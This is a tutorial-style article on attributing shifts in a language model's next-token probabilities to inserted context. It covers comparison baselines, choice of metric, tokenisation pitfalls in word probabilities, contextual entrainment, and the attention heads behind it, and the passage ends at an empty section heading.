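# Attributing changes in a language model's next-token probabilities to inserted context

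## What it means to insert context and measure the change

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Adding a sentence to the text usually changes those probabilities. Attribution means working out how much of the change the added sentence caused and which of its features mattered. A user might want to know whether a chatbot's answer depends on the document it was given, or a hospital might want to know whether a patient's gender changes a model's advice. The basic procedure is to run the model with and without the added text and compare the probabilities, though interpreting the difference takes more care.

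### Tokens, prompts and probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text that a model receives is the prompt. In the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example prompt "So long and thanks for", and their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The next-token distribution lists the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1.

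A chatbot writes by drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the prompt and repeating the process. A researcher can instead read the probabilities directly. For example, to classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin end the prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative". The query is the fixed text after which the researcher reads the probabilities, and the candidate tokens are the tokens whose probabilities the researcher tracks.

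A word is not always a single token, so measuring its probability involves choosing which tokens to count. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, track pairs of words such as "mouse" and "letter" in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each word they take four written forms (with and without an initial capital, with and without a space in front), find the first token of each form, and add up the probabilities of the distinct tokens. If they tracked only "mouse", a shift in probability to "Mouse" would look like a drop in the word's probability.

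The probabilities come from a set of raw scores. For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over the whole vocabulary. For a token a after a prompt x,

p(a | x) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

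where z(a) is the logit of a and the sum runs over every token b. Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of this quantity, the log-probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks.

Next-token probabilities also give the probability of a longer continuation. The researcher multiplies the probability of its first token by the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "Darwin" a probability of 0.9 after "Charles" (both numbers are invented). The probability of "Charles Darwin" is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the change in a sentence's log-probability equals the sum of the changes for its tokens, as *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large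 Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) shows. Longer sentences have more terms in that sum, so Liu and Chu divide by the number of tokens before comparing sentences.

### The comparison with and without

The basic comparison is between p(a | c, q), the probability of a candidate token a when the inserted context c comes before the query q, and p(a | q), the probability of a when the prompt contains only the query. The difference between these probabilities is called the shift. If the prompt also contains other material, such as an instruction, that material must be identical in both runs.

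In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of four words: salt, pepper, water and time. The query is "The soup needs more", and the inserted context is "The cook bought pepper this morning." The insertion raises the logit of "pepper" from 1 to 3 and leaves the other three logits unchanged.

| Token | Logit without insertion | Probability without | Logit with insertion | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
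| salt | 2 | 0.534 | 2 | 0.237 |
| pepper | 1 | 0.197 | 3 | 0.644 |
| water | 1 | 0.197 | 1 | 0.087 |
| time | 0 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.032 |

The probability of "salt" falls by more than half although its logit has not changed. "Pepper" alone raises the sum of the exponentials in the softmax denominator from 13.8 to 31.2, which lowers the probability of every other token. The probabilities of "salt", "water" and "time" are all multiplied by 0.44, so "salt" remains 2.7 times as probable as "water". A researcher who tracked only "salt" might wrongly conclude that the sentence about the cook made "salt" in particular less likely.

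The shift in a token's log-probability exactly equals the change in its own logit minus the change in the logarithm of the sum. The shift is 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 for "salt" and 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 for "pepper". The log-probabilities of "salt" and "water" fall by the same amount, but the probability of "salt" falls by 0.30 and that of "water" by 0.11, so which token seems more affected can depend on the measure.

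Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the probabilities in the table would be the same if the logit of "pepper" had stayed at 1 and the other three had each dropped by 2. A researcher can therefore conclude from the probabilities only that "pepper" gained relative to the other words.

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, and much of the change in probability can occur among the ones nobody tracks. In one condition, Goworek and Dubossarsky inserted an instruction to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse", and then gave a query that "mouse" would naturally complete. On average over 870 ordered word pairs, the probability of the substitute word rose from 0 to 59 per cent, while that of the ordinary word fell from 18 to 2 per cent. The ordinary word lost only 16 points, so the other 43 points of the gain came from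 tokens outside the pair.

### The effect of a text and the effect of one of its properties

Researchers use this kind of data to ask two different questions: how adding a particular text changed the probabilities, and how a single property of that text, such as its meaning, its grammar, or the claim it makes, changed them.

Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the inserted text is the right way to measure the effect of the text as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the text is a good reason for the answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the parts of a prompt that cause a model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the parts that support it. Text can cause an answer without supporting it. In an example from Liu and Chu, placing the sentence "Paris is part of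 France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" sharply raises the probability of "France", although the sentence provides no evidence that Tokyo is in France.

Several features of the inserted sentence could have raised the probability of "France". The sentence contains the word itself, and models tend to favour tokens that have already appeared in the prompt. It also pairs a city with a country and makes a true claim. Inserting or removing the whole sentence changes all of these features at once, so the researcher can measure only their combined effect.

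The accuracy figures that Liu and Chu report show how easily a researcher could misattribute the effect of inserted context. They let models answer factual questions freely and counted the correct answers. Without any inserted context, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4 per cent correctly. Inserting a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered accuracy to 22.4 per cent, a loss of 57 points. A true statement about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France", also lowered accuracy, to 44.7 per cent, so more than half of the loss occurs with no false claim in the prompt. A researcher cannot simply attribute the remaining 22 points to falsehood either, because only the false statement mentions the city in the question.

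To measure the effect of a property, the researcher needs two insertions that differ in that property and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Let c1 be a text that has the property and c0 a control text that lacks it. The researcher then computes p(a | c1, q) − p(a | c0, q). This calculation doesn't require a run without any insertion, because subtracting p(a | q) from both terms leaves the difference unchanged.

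It is hard to find two prompts that differ only in the property being studied. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that any edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the property and the particular words that express it. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, leaving the rest of the wording alone, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent of cases. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance. These results do not show that the model is especially sensitive to gender, but they do not rule out an effect either. A count of changed answers ignores the direction of the changes, and in a separate test on occupational biographies Yang and colleagues did detect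 a consistent gender bias.

"The effect of gender" may also not be a single quantity. A prompt can convey that a patient is female through pronouns or through an explicit line in the notes, and the model may respond differently to each. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) offers a definition that addresses this problem for texts and their human readers. It splits a text into the attribute under study and everything else. The isolated effect of the attribute is the average difference in readers' responses between texts that have it and texts that lack it, when the rest of the text varies over the same range in both cases. For the natural effect, the rest of the text is whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Humorous film scripts, for instance, are also likely to be optimistic, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of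 optimism.

The same distinction applies to language models, and which effect to estimate depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to keep a paragraph in a prompt has reason to care about all of its effects, whereas someone who wants to know whether a model responds to the falsity of a claim needs to isolate the effect of that falsity.

### How this differs from experiments on people

In one respect, experiments on language models are much easier than experiments on people. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on an individual as the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome the same individual would have had under an alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend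 that year on the standard one, so one of the two test scores never exists. Researchers usually respond by randomly assigning many people to the two conditions and comparing averages.

Holland points out that flicking a light switch on and off and watching the lamp reveals the switch's effect only under two assumptions. The first, temporal stability, is that the outcome without the treatment does not depend on when one measures it. The second, causal transience, is that the earlier measurement does not affect the later one.

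Both assumptions are very nearly true of a language model by construction. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the network's internal activations but not its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A researcher who starts each run from a fresh prompt can therefore measure the same model on the same item with and without the insertion, in either order. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this to generate artificial data with both outcomes, as a benchmark for methods that ordinarily have access to only one.

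In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo answer a Bank of England household survey as a series of simulated people. Each prompt described a person's characteristics, such as age and income, and some prompts also included recent price figures, such as food inflation of 17 per cent. With randomness in the answers set to its minimum, the average estimate of current inflation was 10.8 per cent with the figures and 3.2 per cent without them. The difference of 7.6 percentage points is the average change in the same simulated person's answer when the prompt included the figures.

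This advantage holds only if both runs use the same model. When Anesti and colleagues asked successive OpenAI models the question without the price figures, the average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each later year of release. If a study took its two measurements from different releases, its estimate of the insertion's effect would include that trend.

Even with access to both outcomes, a researcher must also choose what the alternative should be. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and Anesti and colleagues accordingly allow for two versions of the untreated prompt. One omits the price figures, so the comparison measures the effect of supplying them. The other replaces them with long-run averages, such as 2.4 per cent for food, so the comparison measures the effect of the figures being high.

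### The steps of a study

A researcher first chooses how to measure the change. Goworek and Dubossarsky subtract probabilities, Liu and Chu subtract log-probabilities, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower bound. The researcher then compares the result with no insertion if the question is about the inserted text as a whole, or with a control insertion if the question is about one property of it.

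The next step is to average the shifts, because a shift measured with one query and one wording may be specific to that combination. Goworek and Dubossarsky average over ten sentences for each pair of words and then over their 870 pairs, but they caution that the pairs are not fully independent because they all come from the same 30 words.

If the inserted context has several parts, the researcher must also estimate how much each part contributed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by removing random subsets of sentences, running the model again each time, and using the results to fit a score for each sentence. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The researcher then checks the scores against new runs of the model. If the scores are accurate, removing a high-scoring sentence should lower the probability of the response more than removing a low-scoring one.

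## Expressing the shift as a number

Suppose an inserted sentence raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.12 after one query and from 0.50 to 0.62 after another. The second shift is larger in percentage points (12 versus 10), but the first is larger as a ratio (6 versus 1.24). So the choice among the common measures determines which shift is larger and by how much. The figures below use natural logarithms.

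| Measure | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability ratio | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds difference | 1.90 | 0.49 |
| KL divergence, with all other tokens grouped together | 0.12 | 0.03 |

### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

The probability difference, p(a | c, q) − p(a | q), is the easiest measure to interpret. If a model samples its next token from the distribution, a difference of 0.10 means ten more draws of that token in every hundred, on average. However, the same change inside the model can produce very different probability differences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses this problem for experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model into another. It points out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point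 or by 40, depending on where it started. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.0015 to 0.011 and a probability of 0.50 to 0.88. The possible increase is also limited for tokens that are already likely, since a token that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05.

The log-probability ratio is log p(a | c, q) − log p(a | q). It equals a quantity from information theory called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

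PMI(a; c | q) = log [ p(a, c | q) / ( p(a | q) p(c | q) ) ].

By the chain rule, p(a, c | q) = p(a | c, q) p(c | q). The factor p(c | q) then cancels, leaving the log-probability ratio log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)], as *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) shows. Strictly, p(a | q) is an average over everything that could have appeared in place of c. A run with no insertion uses one particular prompt, so the model's probabilities may differ from that average.

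This measure exaggerates changes among very improbable tokens. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 4.6, more than anything in the table, although the model would almost never produce the token in either case. The measure also understates changes in probabilities near 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 scores only 0.10, although the total probability of all other tokens falls by 90%.

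The log-odds difference avoids this second problem. It equals the log-probability ratio for the token minus the same ratio for all other tokens combined. In the first column of the table, the combined probability of the other tokens falls from 0.98 to 0.88, a log ratio of −0.11, so the log-odds difference is 1.79 − (−0.11) = 1.90. A rise from 0.02 to 0.12 therefore has the same magnitude as a fall from 0.98 to 0.88.

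In the earlier soup example, the log-odds of "pepper" rise by exactly 2, as does its logit, whereas its log-probability rises by 1.19. But the log-odds of "salt" fall by 1.31 and those of "water" by 0.94, although neither logit changed. A token's log-odds compare its probability with the combined probability of all other tokens, so they shift when any other token's logit changes.

A researcher comparing two particular answers can track the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. This equals the difference between their logits, and other tokens do not affect it. For "salt" and "water", for example, the change is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when several measures disagree, but they warn that it can rise because the wrong answer became less likely. If the right answer stays at 0.10 while the wrong one falls from 0.60 to 0.20, the measure rises by 1.10. An insertion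 that merely disrupted the model's predictions and flattened its distribution could have this effect.

The choice of measure has changed the findings of experiments. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and found that the last token of a sentence's subject appeared much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. The choice of measure can also determine whether two insertions seem to reinforce each other.

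### The size of the change across all tokens

All of these measures follow one or two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete distributions. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, call it the persuasion score of a context:

KL = Σ p(a | c, q) log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. Each term is a log-probability ratio weighted by the answer's probability with the context in place. In the soup example, "pepper" contributes 0.644 × 1.186 and the other three words together contribute −0.356 × 0.814, for a total of 0.47 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because scoring every possible answer would cost too much, Du and colleagues apply the formula to the next-token distribution.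 In a separate clause of their framework, averaging the persuasion score over contexts gives a susceptibility score for the query.

Because of the weighting, a correct answer that falls from 0.30 to 0.001 contributes only −0.006 to the sum, and the change shows up almost entirely in the terms for tokens that gained probability. Swapping the two distributions also changes the result, from 0.47 to 0.42 in the soup example, so a study has to state which one it used for the weights.

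KL divergence gives the size of a shift but not its direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the official language of Austria, where four possible answers each start with a probability of 0.25. One context moves all the probability to German and another moves it all to English. The KL divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats, in both cases, so a researcher could not use it to tell which context had persuaded the model that the answer was German. The measure also counts changes that may not matter to the study, such as a shift from "German" to "The" at the start of an answer.

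### Movement toward a target

To restore the direction, Nguyen and colleagues propose a targeted persuasion score. The researcher first specifies a target distribution, for instance one with all its probability on German. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as a quantity of material to be moved. The researcher sets a cost for moving one unit of probability from each answer to each other answer, and the distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other. If W is this distance and σ is the target, then

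score = W(p(· | q), σ) − W(p(· | c, q), σ).

A positive score means that the context brought the model closer to the target.

In the basic form, the target puts all its probability on one answer, a\*. Moving probability from any other answer to a\* costs 1 per unit, and every other move is free. Only one plan can then turn the model's distribution into the target: everything that is not already on a\* must move there. The amount to be moved is 1 − p(a\*), so that is the distance. Substituting it into the definition gives

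[1 − p(a\* | q)] − [1 − p(a\* | c, q)] = p(a\* | c, q) − p(a\* | q).

The basic score is therefore the change in the target answer's probability. In the Austrian example, the context that moves all the probability to German scores 0.75, and the one that moves it all to English scores −0.25. The paper's printed cost formula swaps the two answers, which would make every score 0, but its verbal definition and examples agree with the derivation above.

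The Wasserstein distance adds information to the basic score only when some wrong answers are closer to the target than others. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between two ratings as their difference divided by 9. With a target of 9, the score is then the rise in the model's average rating divided by 9, if the model always answers with a rating. A context that moves the model from answering 2 with certainty to answering 4 with certainty scores 0.22, whereas the basic score is 0 because the probability of a 9 has not changed. But the published formula assigns a distance of zero to answers off the scale, so a context that merely led the model to begin with a word instead of a digit would count as having moved it toward the target. For answers in words, a third version bases the distance on how much the answers differ in meaning, using numerical representations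 of the text.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the basic score on 500 questions about official languages. Before each question they inserted a false statement, such as "The official language of Brazil is French", and used the language it named as the target. Scores were generally higher when Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct's most probable answer switched to the false one. This is nearly guaranteed, because an answer usually needs a large gain in probability to overtake the original. More informatively, some contexts scored highly without changing the top answer, so a count of changed answers would have missed their effect.

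In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues took 100 words with four dictionary senses each, such as "run", and asked the model to choose the most suitable definition. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each sense, and each sentence served as inserted context. The score toward the intended sense was significantly above zero for all but 7.75 per cent of the 400 senses, and scores toward the other senses were always significantly below zero. The prompt with context also included the instruction to choose "based on the given sentence", which may account for part of the shift.

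A score near zero does not by itself mean that the inserted sentences were unpersuasive, because the probability may already have been too high to rise much. For "charm", sentences for three of its senses raised the probability of the intended definition by 0.98 or 0.99, while sentences for the fourth, "attract; cause to be enamored", scored −0.001. Given the query alone, the first three definitions can have had a combined probability of at most about 0.05, so the model probably already gave the fourth a high probability.

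The same problem affects a comparison between positive and negative film reviews. Nguyen and colleagues added negative reviews for films the model had rated above the midpoint and positive reviews for films it had rated below. Negative reviews had higher scores when there were only a few reviews, but this advantage disappeared as the number grew. However, the two groups of films may have started at different distances from their targets, which would leave one kind of review more room to change the model's rating.

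Their test of contradictory text avoids this difficulty by keeping the film and the reviews the same and changing only the order. For each of 1,000 films, they combined nine positive reviews with one negative review, placed the negative one in each of the ten positions in turn, and looked for positions whose scores were far from the median of the ten. In Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes, the negative review lowered the rating-based score significantly more at the start or end than in the middle, most clearly in the smallest model. The basic score showed this pattern less clearly. The model's single most probable rating didn't show it, but that rating changes only when another becomes more probable, so it misses smaller shifts. The effect of position also appeared in a Llama model but was unclear in Gemma 7B.

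The score's sign mattered in a study of British party manifestos, in which the model rated sentences on a five-point left-right scale and the target was the experts' average rating. Detailed definitions moved the model toward the experts by only 0.011 on average for social policy and 0.016 for economic policy. Five worked examples moved it 0.062 toward the experts on social policy but 0.072 away from them on economic policy. With KL divergence, which is never negative, both movements would have counted as persuasion.

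### Reading the probability of a word

Every measure so far requires knowing p(a | c, q). If a is a word, the researcher has to calculate this probability from token probabilities, and the obvious calculation is often wrong.

Most tokenisers attach a space to the front of a word's first token. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example of "mat" and "matron", which GPT-2 represents as " mat" and as " mat" followed by "ron". The probability of " mat" therefore includes the cases where the model goes on to write "matron", and "matron" can never appear more probable than "mat", even in a sentence where it makes far more sense. The probabilities of all words can also add up to more than 1. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 1 to " mat" and then to "ron", the standard calculation gives both "mat" and "matron"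 a probability of 1.

The correction is to include the probability that the word ends. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive it for tokenisers of this kind:

p(word | text) = p(word's tokens | text) × B(text + word) / B(text),

where B is the probability that the next token begins a new word or that the text ends. Depending on how the researcher defines a word, punctuation may count as a new beginning too.

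This can reverse the sign of a shift. Suppose that " mat" has a probability of 0.10 without an insertion and that a new word follows it 80 per cent of the time. After a sentence about a hospital is inserted, " mat" rises to 0.20, but a new word follows it only 30 per cent of the time because "ron", which completes "matron", has become likely. If B(text) is 1 in both cases, the probability of the word "mat" falls from 0.08 to 0.06, even though the probability of the token " mat" doubles.

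In published work the correction has had smaller effects. Both papers tested how it changes the ability of a word's surprisal, its negative log-probability, to predict human reading times. Oh and Schuler found the correction made the predictions worse, while Pimentel and Meister found a small but consistent improvement on data that included the same two collections of texts. Oh and Schuler suspect the difference comes from the statistical models. In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) object to treating the space after a word as the correct one to include. They recommend converting the model's token probabilities into probabilities of character strings, so that researchers can measure any stretch of text they choose.

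Spaces at the end of the query matter even more. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98, but when they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" was only 0.0000005. The tokeniser had made the final space a separate token, whereas the model normally produces the space and the word as a single token. An experimenter who left such a space in the query would find that the probability of "one" was near zero with and without the insertion, and might conclude that the insertion had no effect.

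Vieira and colleagues solve this by summing the probabilities of every token sequence that spells out the required characters. Each sequence stops as soon as it has covered those characters, so its last token may run past them. GPT-2 has 36,608 such sequences for the string "Hello, worl", but the one ending in the token " world" accounts for most of the total. In tests on four newer models, keeping only a small number of the most probable sequences gave a good approximation.

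Adding up the probabilities of a word's capitalised and uncapitalised forms, as Goworek and Dubossarsky did, deals with one more source of error, but not with synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out that different correct answers compete for probability. If an insertion leads a model to write "car" instead of "automobile", a researcher who tracks only "car" will record a large shift even though the answer means the same thing.

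### Answers of several tokens

As a shortcut, many studies measure only the probability of an answer's first token. Nguyen and colleagues do this and acknowledge that the signal is noisy when the original answer and the one suggested by the context begin with the same token. For instance, an insertion that changed a model's answer from "New York" to "New Delhi" might leave the probability of "New" almost unchanged.

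A further problem is that chat models do not always begin with the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures in multiple-choice tests. The model may begin with words such as "I believe the answer is A", so that the first token is not an option at all. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", so that the first token looks like a choice of A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the most probable first token differed from the written answer in 51.4 per cent of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat. Cappelletti and colleagues reduce both failures by starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:". In a study of inserted context, that phrase becomes part of the query and has to be the same in every run.

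The alternative is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. The answers must then form a prefix-free set, in which no answer is the beginning of another. "New York" and "New York City" break this rule because every text that begins with the second also begins with the first, so adding their probabilities counts some texts twice. Pimentel and Meister fix this by dropping the longer string. The targeted persuasion score also requires that every possible text begin with one of the answers, so that their probabilities add up to 1, which in practice means including a category for everything else.

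### Sentences of different lengths

Liu and Chu allow for length by dividing a sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, reports the objection that the result depends on the tokeniser. If one model splits a sentence into 10 tokens and another into 15, the same total change gives different averages. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this.

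Dividing by the number of tokens matters less for a shift in one sentence than for a raw score. The sentence has the same length with and without the insertion, so dividing can change the size of the shift but not its sign. It can, however, change which of two sentences seems more affected. A fall of 1.0 over 5 tokens is smaller in total than a fall of 2.0 over 20 tokens, but larger per token (0.2 against 0.1). An average also doesn't show whether the change was spread across the sentence or came from a single word.

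Another adjustment subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes measuring this after a placeholder such as "Answer:". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) discusses a related score that subtracts the log-frequency of each word and divides by the number of words. These adjustments help in comparing different answers after one prompt. The subtractions don't change the shift for a single answer, because they remove the same amount from both runs.

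Normalised scores also lose their meaning as probabilities. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that exponentiating a PMI-adjusted score can give a result above 1. A researcher therefore cannot convert such a score into log-odds or use it as the probability in the basic targeted score. The paper also compares six Norwegian models under two evaluation methods, which produced largely opposite rankings. Only one method divided scores by the number of characters, but the methods also differed in how they presented questions and computed results, so we cannot attribute the reversal to normalisation alone.

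## The no-insertion baseline and what else an insertion changes

The no-insertion baseline is the same prompt without the inserted text. Comparing against it measures the combined effect of everything the insertion changes. In the earlier soup example, the sentence about the cook puts the word "pepper" into the prompt, reinforces the topic of cooking and sets a pattern of short, plain statements. It also lengthens the prompt and moves the query from the beginning to a later position. Any of these changes could alter the probability of "pepper", even if the model didn't use the information that the cook had bought some.

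### Words that have already appeared

The best-documented of these side effects is contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable because it appeared earlier in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named the effect and measured it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They built their prompts from a dataset of simple facts covering 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals. Before each query they inserted one of four kinds of context. For the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts were:

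- related, a true statement of the same kind about another subject ("On the inside, bananas are white.")
- irrelevant, a true statement of a different kind ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.")
- random, a single word chosen by chance ("Promotion")
- counterfactual, a false version of the related statement ("On the inside, bananas are green.")

They tracked the correct answer, "orange", and a distractor, the word the context supplies ("white", "Ottawa" and so on). The averages for Llama-3.1-8B over all relations were as follows.

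| Context | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.1 | 0.0048 to 0.03 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | +4.9 | 0.00008 to 0.0025 | 0.38 to 0.35 |
| Random | +4.0 | 0.0003 to 0.0035 | 0.38 to 0.34 |

Niu and colleagues report that distractors typically start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, which the context can multiply by 10 to 100. Related contexts raise the probability less on average, about sixfold, because "white" is already a fairly plausible answer to a question about colour. After an irrelevant statement, the distractor's probability rises thirtyfold but still reaches only 0.25 per cent, so the model would write it about once in 400 attempts.

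The random words are the clearest evidence that repetition alone is enough to raise a word's probability. Researchers already knew of another kind of copying, called induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B tends to predict B when A appears again. A related context can trigger induction because the words just before "white" resemble the end of the query. The single word "Promotion" has no connection with mangoes, and it cannot trigger induction because no words come before it.

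The size of the effect still depends on what the inserted text means. False statements distracted the models more than true ones did. For example, when the query asked where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" had a stronger effect than "Japan is in Asia". The false statement is about Japan, so it gives no answer, true or false, to the question about Greece.

Entrainment complicates many experiments that compare a prompt with and without an insertion. In the earlier redefinition experiment, for example, the instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" contains the word "mouse", so the probability of "mouse" may rise partly because the word already appears in the prompt.

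### Topic, format and the correct answer

The probability of the correct answer also changes, even though that answer does not appear in any of these contexts. Related statements usually raise this probability. Niu and colleagues give the example "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete with words like "love" and "football". After the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", its top answers included "Spanish". The sentence shows that the query should be completed with the name of a language, though it contains no information about Argentina.

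The detailed results suggest that a context may not even need to be on topic to raise the probability of the correct answer. For queries about national languages, a related statement raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.23 to 0.56, and an irrelevant statement raised it by the same amount. A random word lowered it from 0.22 to 0.18. The related and irrelevant contexts were both plain statements of fact, so much of the benefit may have come from showing the model what kind of text it was completing. For most other relations, irrelevant statements lowered the probability of the correct answer.

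In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated why irrelevant text harms correct answers. They found that the correct answer's own logit falls, in addition to the effect of entrainment, which raises the distractor's probability and so lowers every other token's. Placing "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

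A fall in a logit can make the harm look larger than it is, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant statements lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.23 on average. If the other logits had stayed the same, that drop would have reduced a probability of 0.38 to about 0.15. The average probability fell only from 0.38 to 0.35, which suggests that the logits of competing tokens fell too.

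### The attention heads behind the effect

Language models of this kind contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each one a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Networks learn through many small adjustments, which a two-position switch does not allow, so they used differentiable masking. This method gives each head an adjustable number that controls how likely its switch is to be on. Training changes these numbers to raise the correct answer's logit relative to the distractor's while switching off as few heads as possible.

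For countries and capitals, this procedure selected 36 heads, or 3.5 per cent of the total. On test examples not used in the selection, the related context raised the distractor's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 with the heads on, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with them off. The distractor's average rank among all tokens rose from 1,757th to 38th with the heads on, but only from 1,707th to 1,290th with them off. Other abilities changed little when the heads were off. For instance, accuracy on a translation task with one worked example fell from 74.4 to 73.0 per cent, counting an answer as correct if it was in the model's top three tokens.

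Masking does more to the model than remove entrainment. For the inside colours of fruit, the correct answer's logit exceeded the distractor's by about 2.4 with no context and 1.0 with a related statement. After masking, the gap was 11.2. The training procedure rewards the widest possible gap and does not stop when the gap returns to its no-context value. The size of the change after masking therefore does not measure how much entrainment contributed to the original shift.

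The selected heads are not a unique set either. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times for capitals, each run selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs had 32 to 55 per cent of their combined heads in common. This is far above the 3 to 5 per cent expected by chance, but several combinations of heads may still work about equally well.

Because each relation produced a different set of heads, Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the relation. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revised this conclusion. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" for 19 types of relation, and measured the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distractor. The inserted statement reduces this gap, so they calculated how much of the reduction was reversed by switching off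 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with 1 meaning a full recovery. Heads found by searching all the relations together scored 1.46 on average, slightly more than heads found separately for each relation (1.40). Heads that the separate searches rarely selected scored only 0.08. The relation still mattered somewhat, since heads found for one relation worked best on that relation and next best on similar ones. The scores above 1 again show that switching off heads does more than undo the effect of the context.

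The attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues studied in *The Intrusion Pathway* offer a partial explanation for the harm to correct answers. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions it can read, so attending to an inserted sentence leaves less for other positions. Without an insertion, these heads read mainly from the query and the start of the prompt. When an irrelevant sentence was inserted, they shifted some of their attention to it. They then contributed more to words associated with the distractor and less to the correct answer, mostly because they drew less from the query. Preventing about ten such heads per model from reading the inserted text recovered an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The remaining loss presumably has other causes.

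### From single tokens to whole sentences

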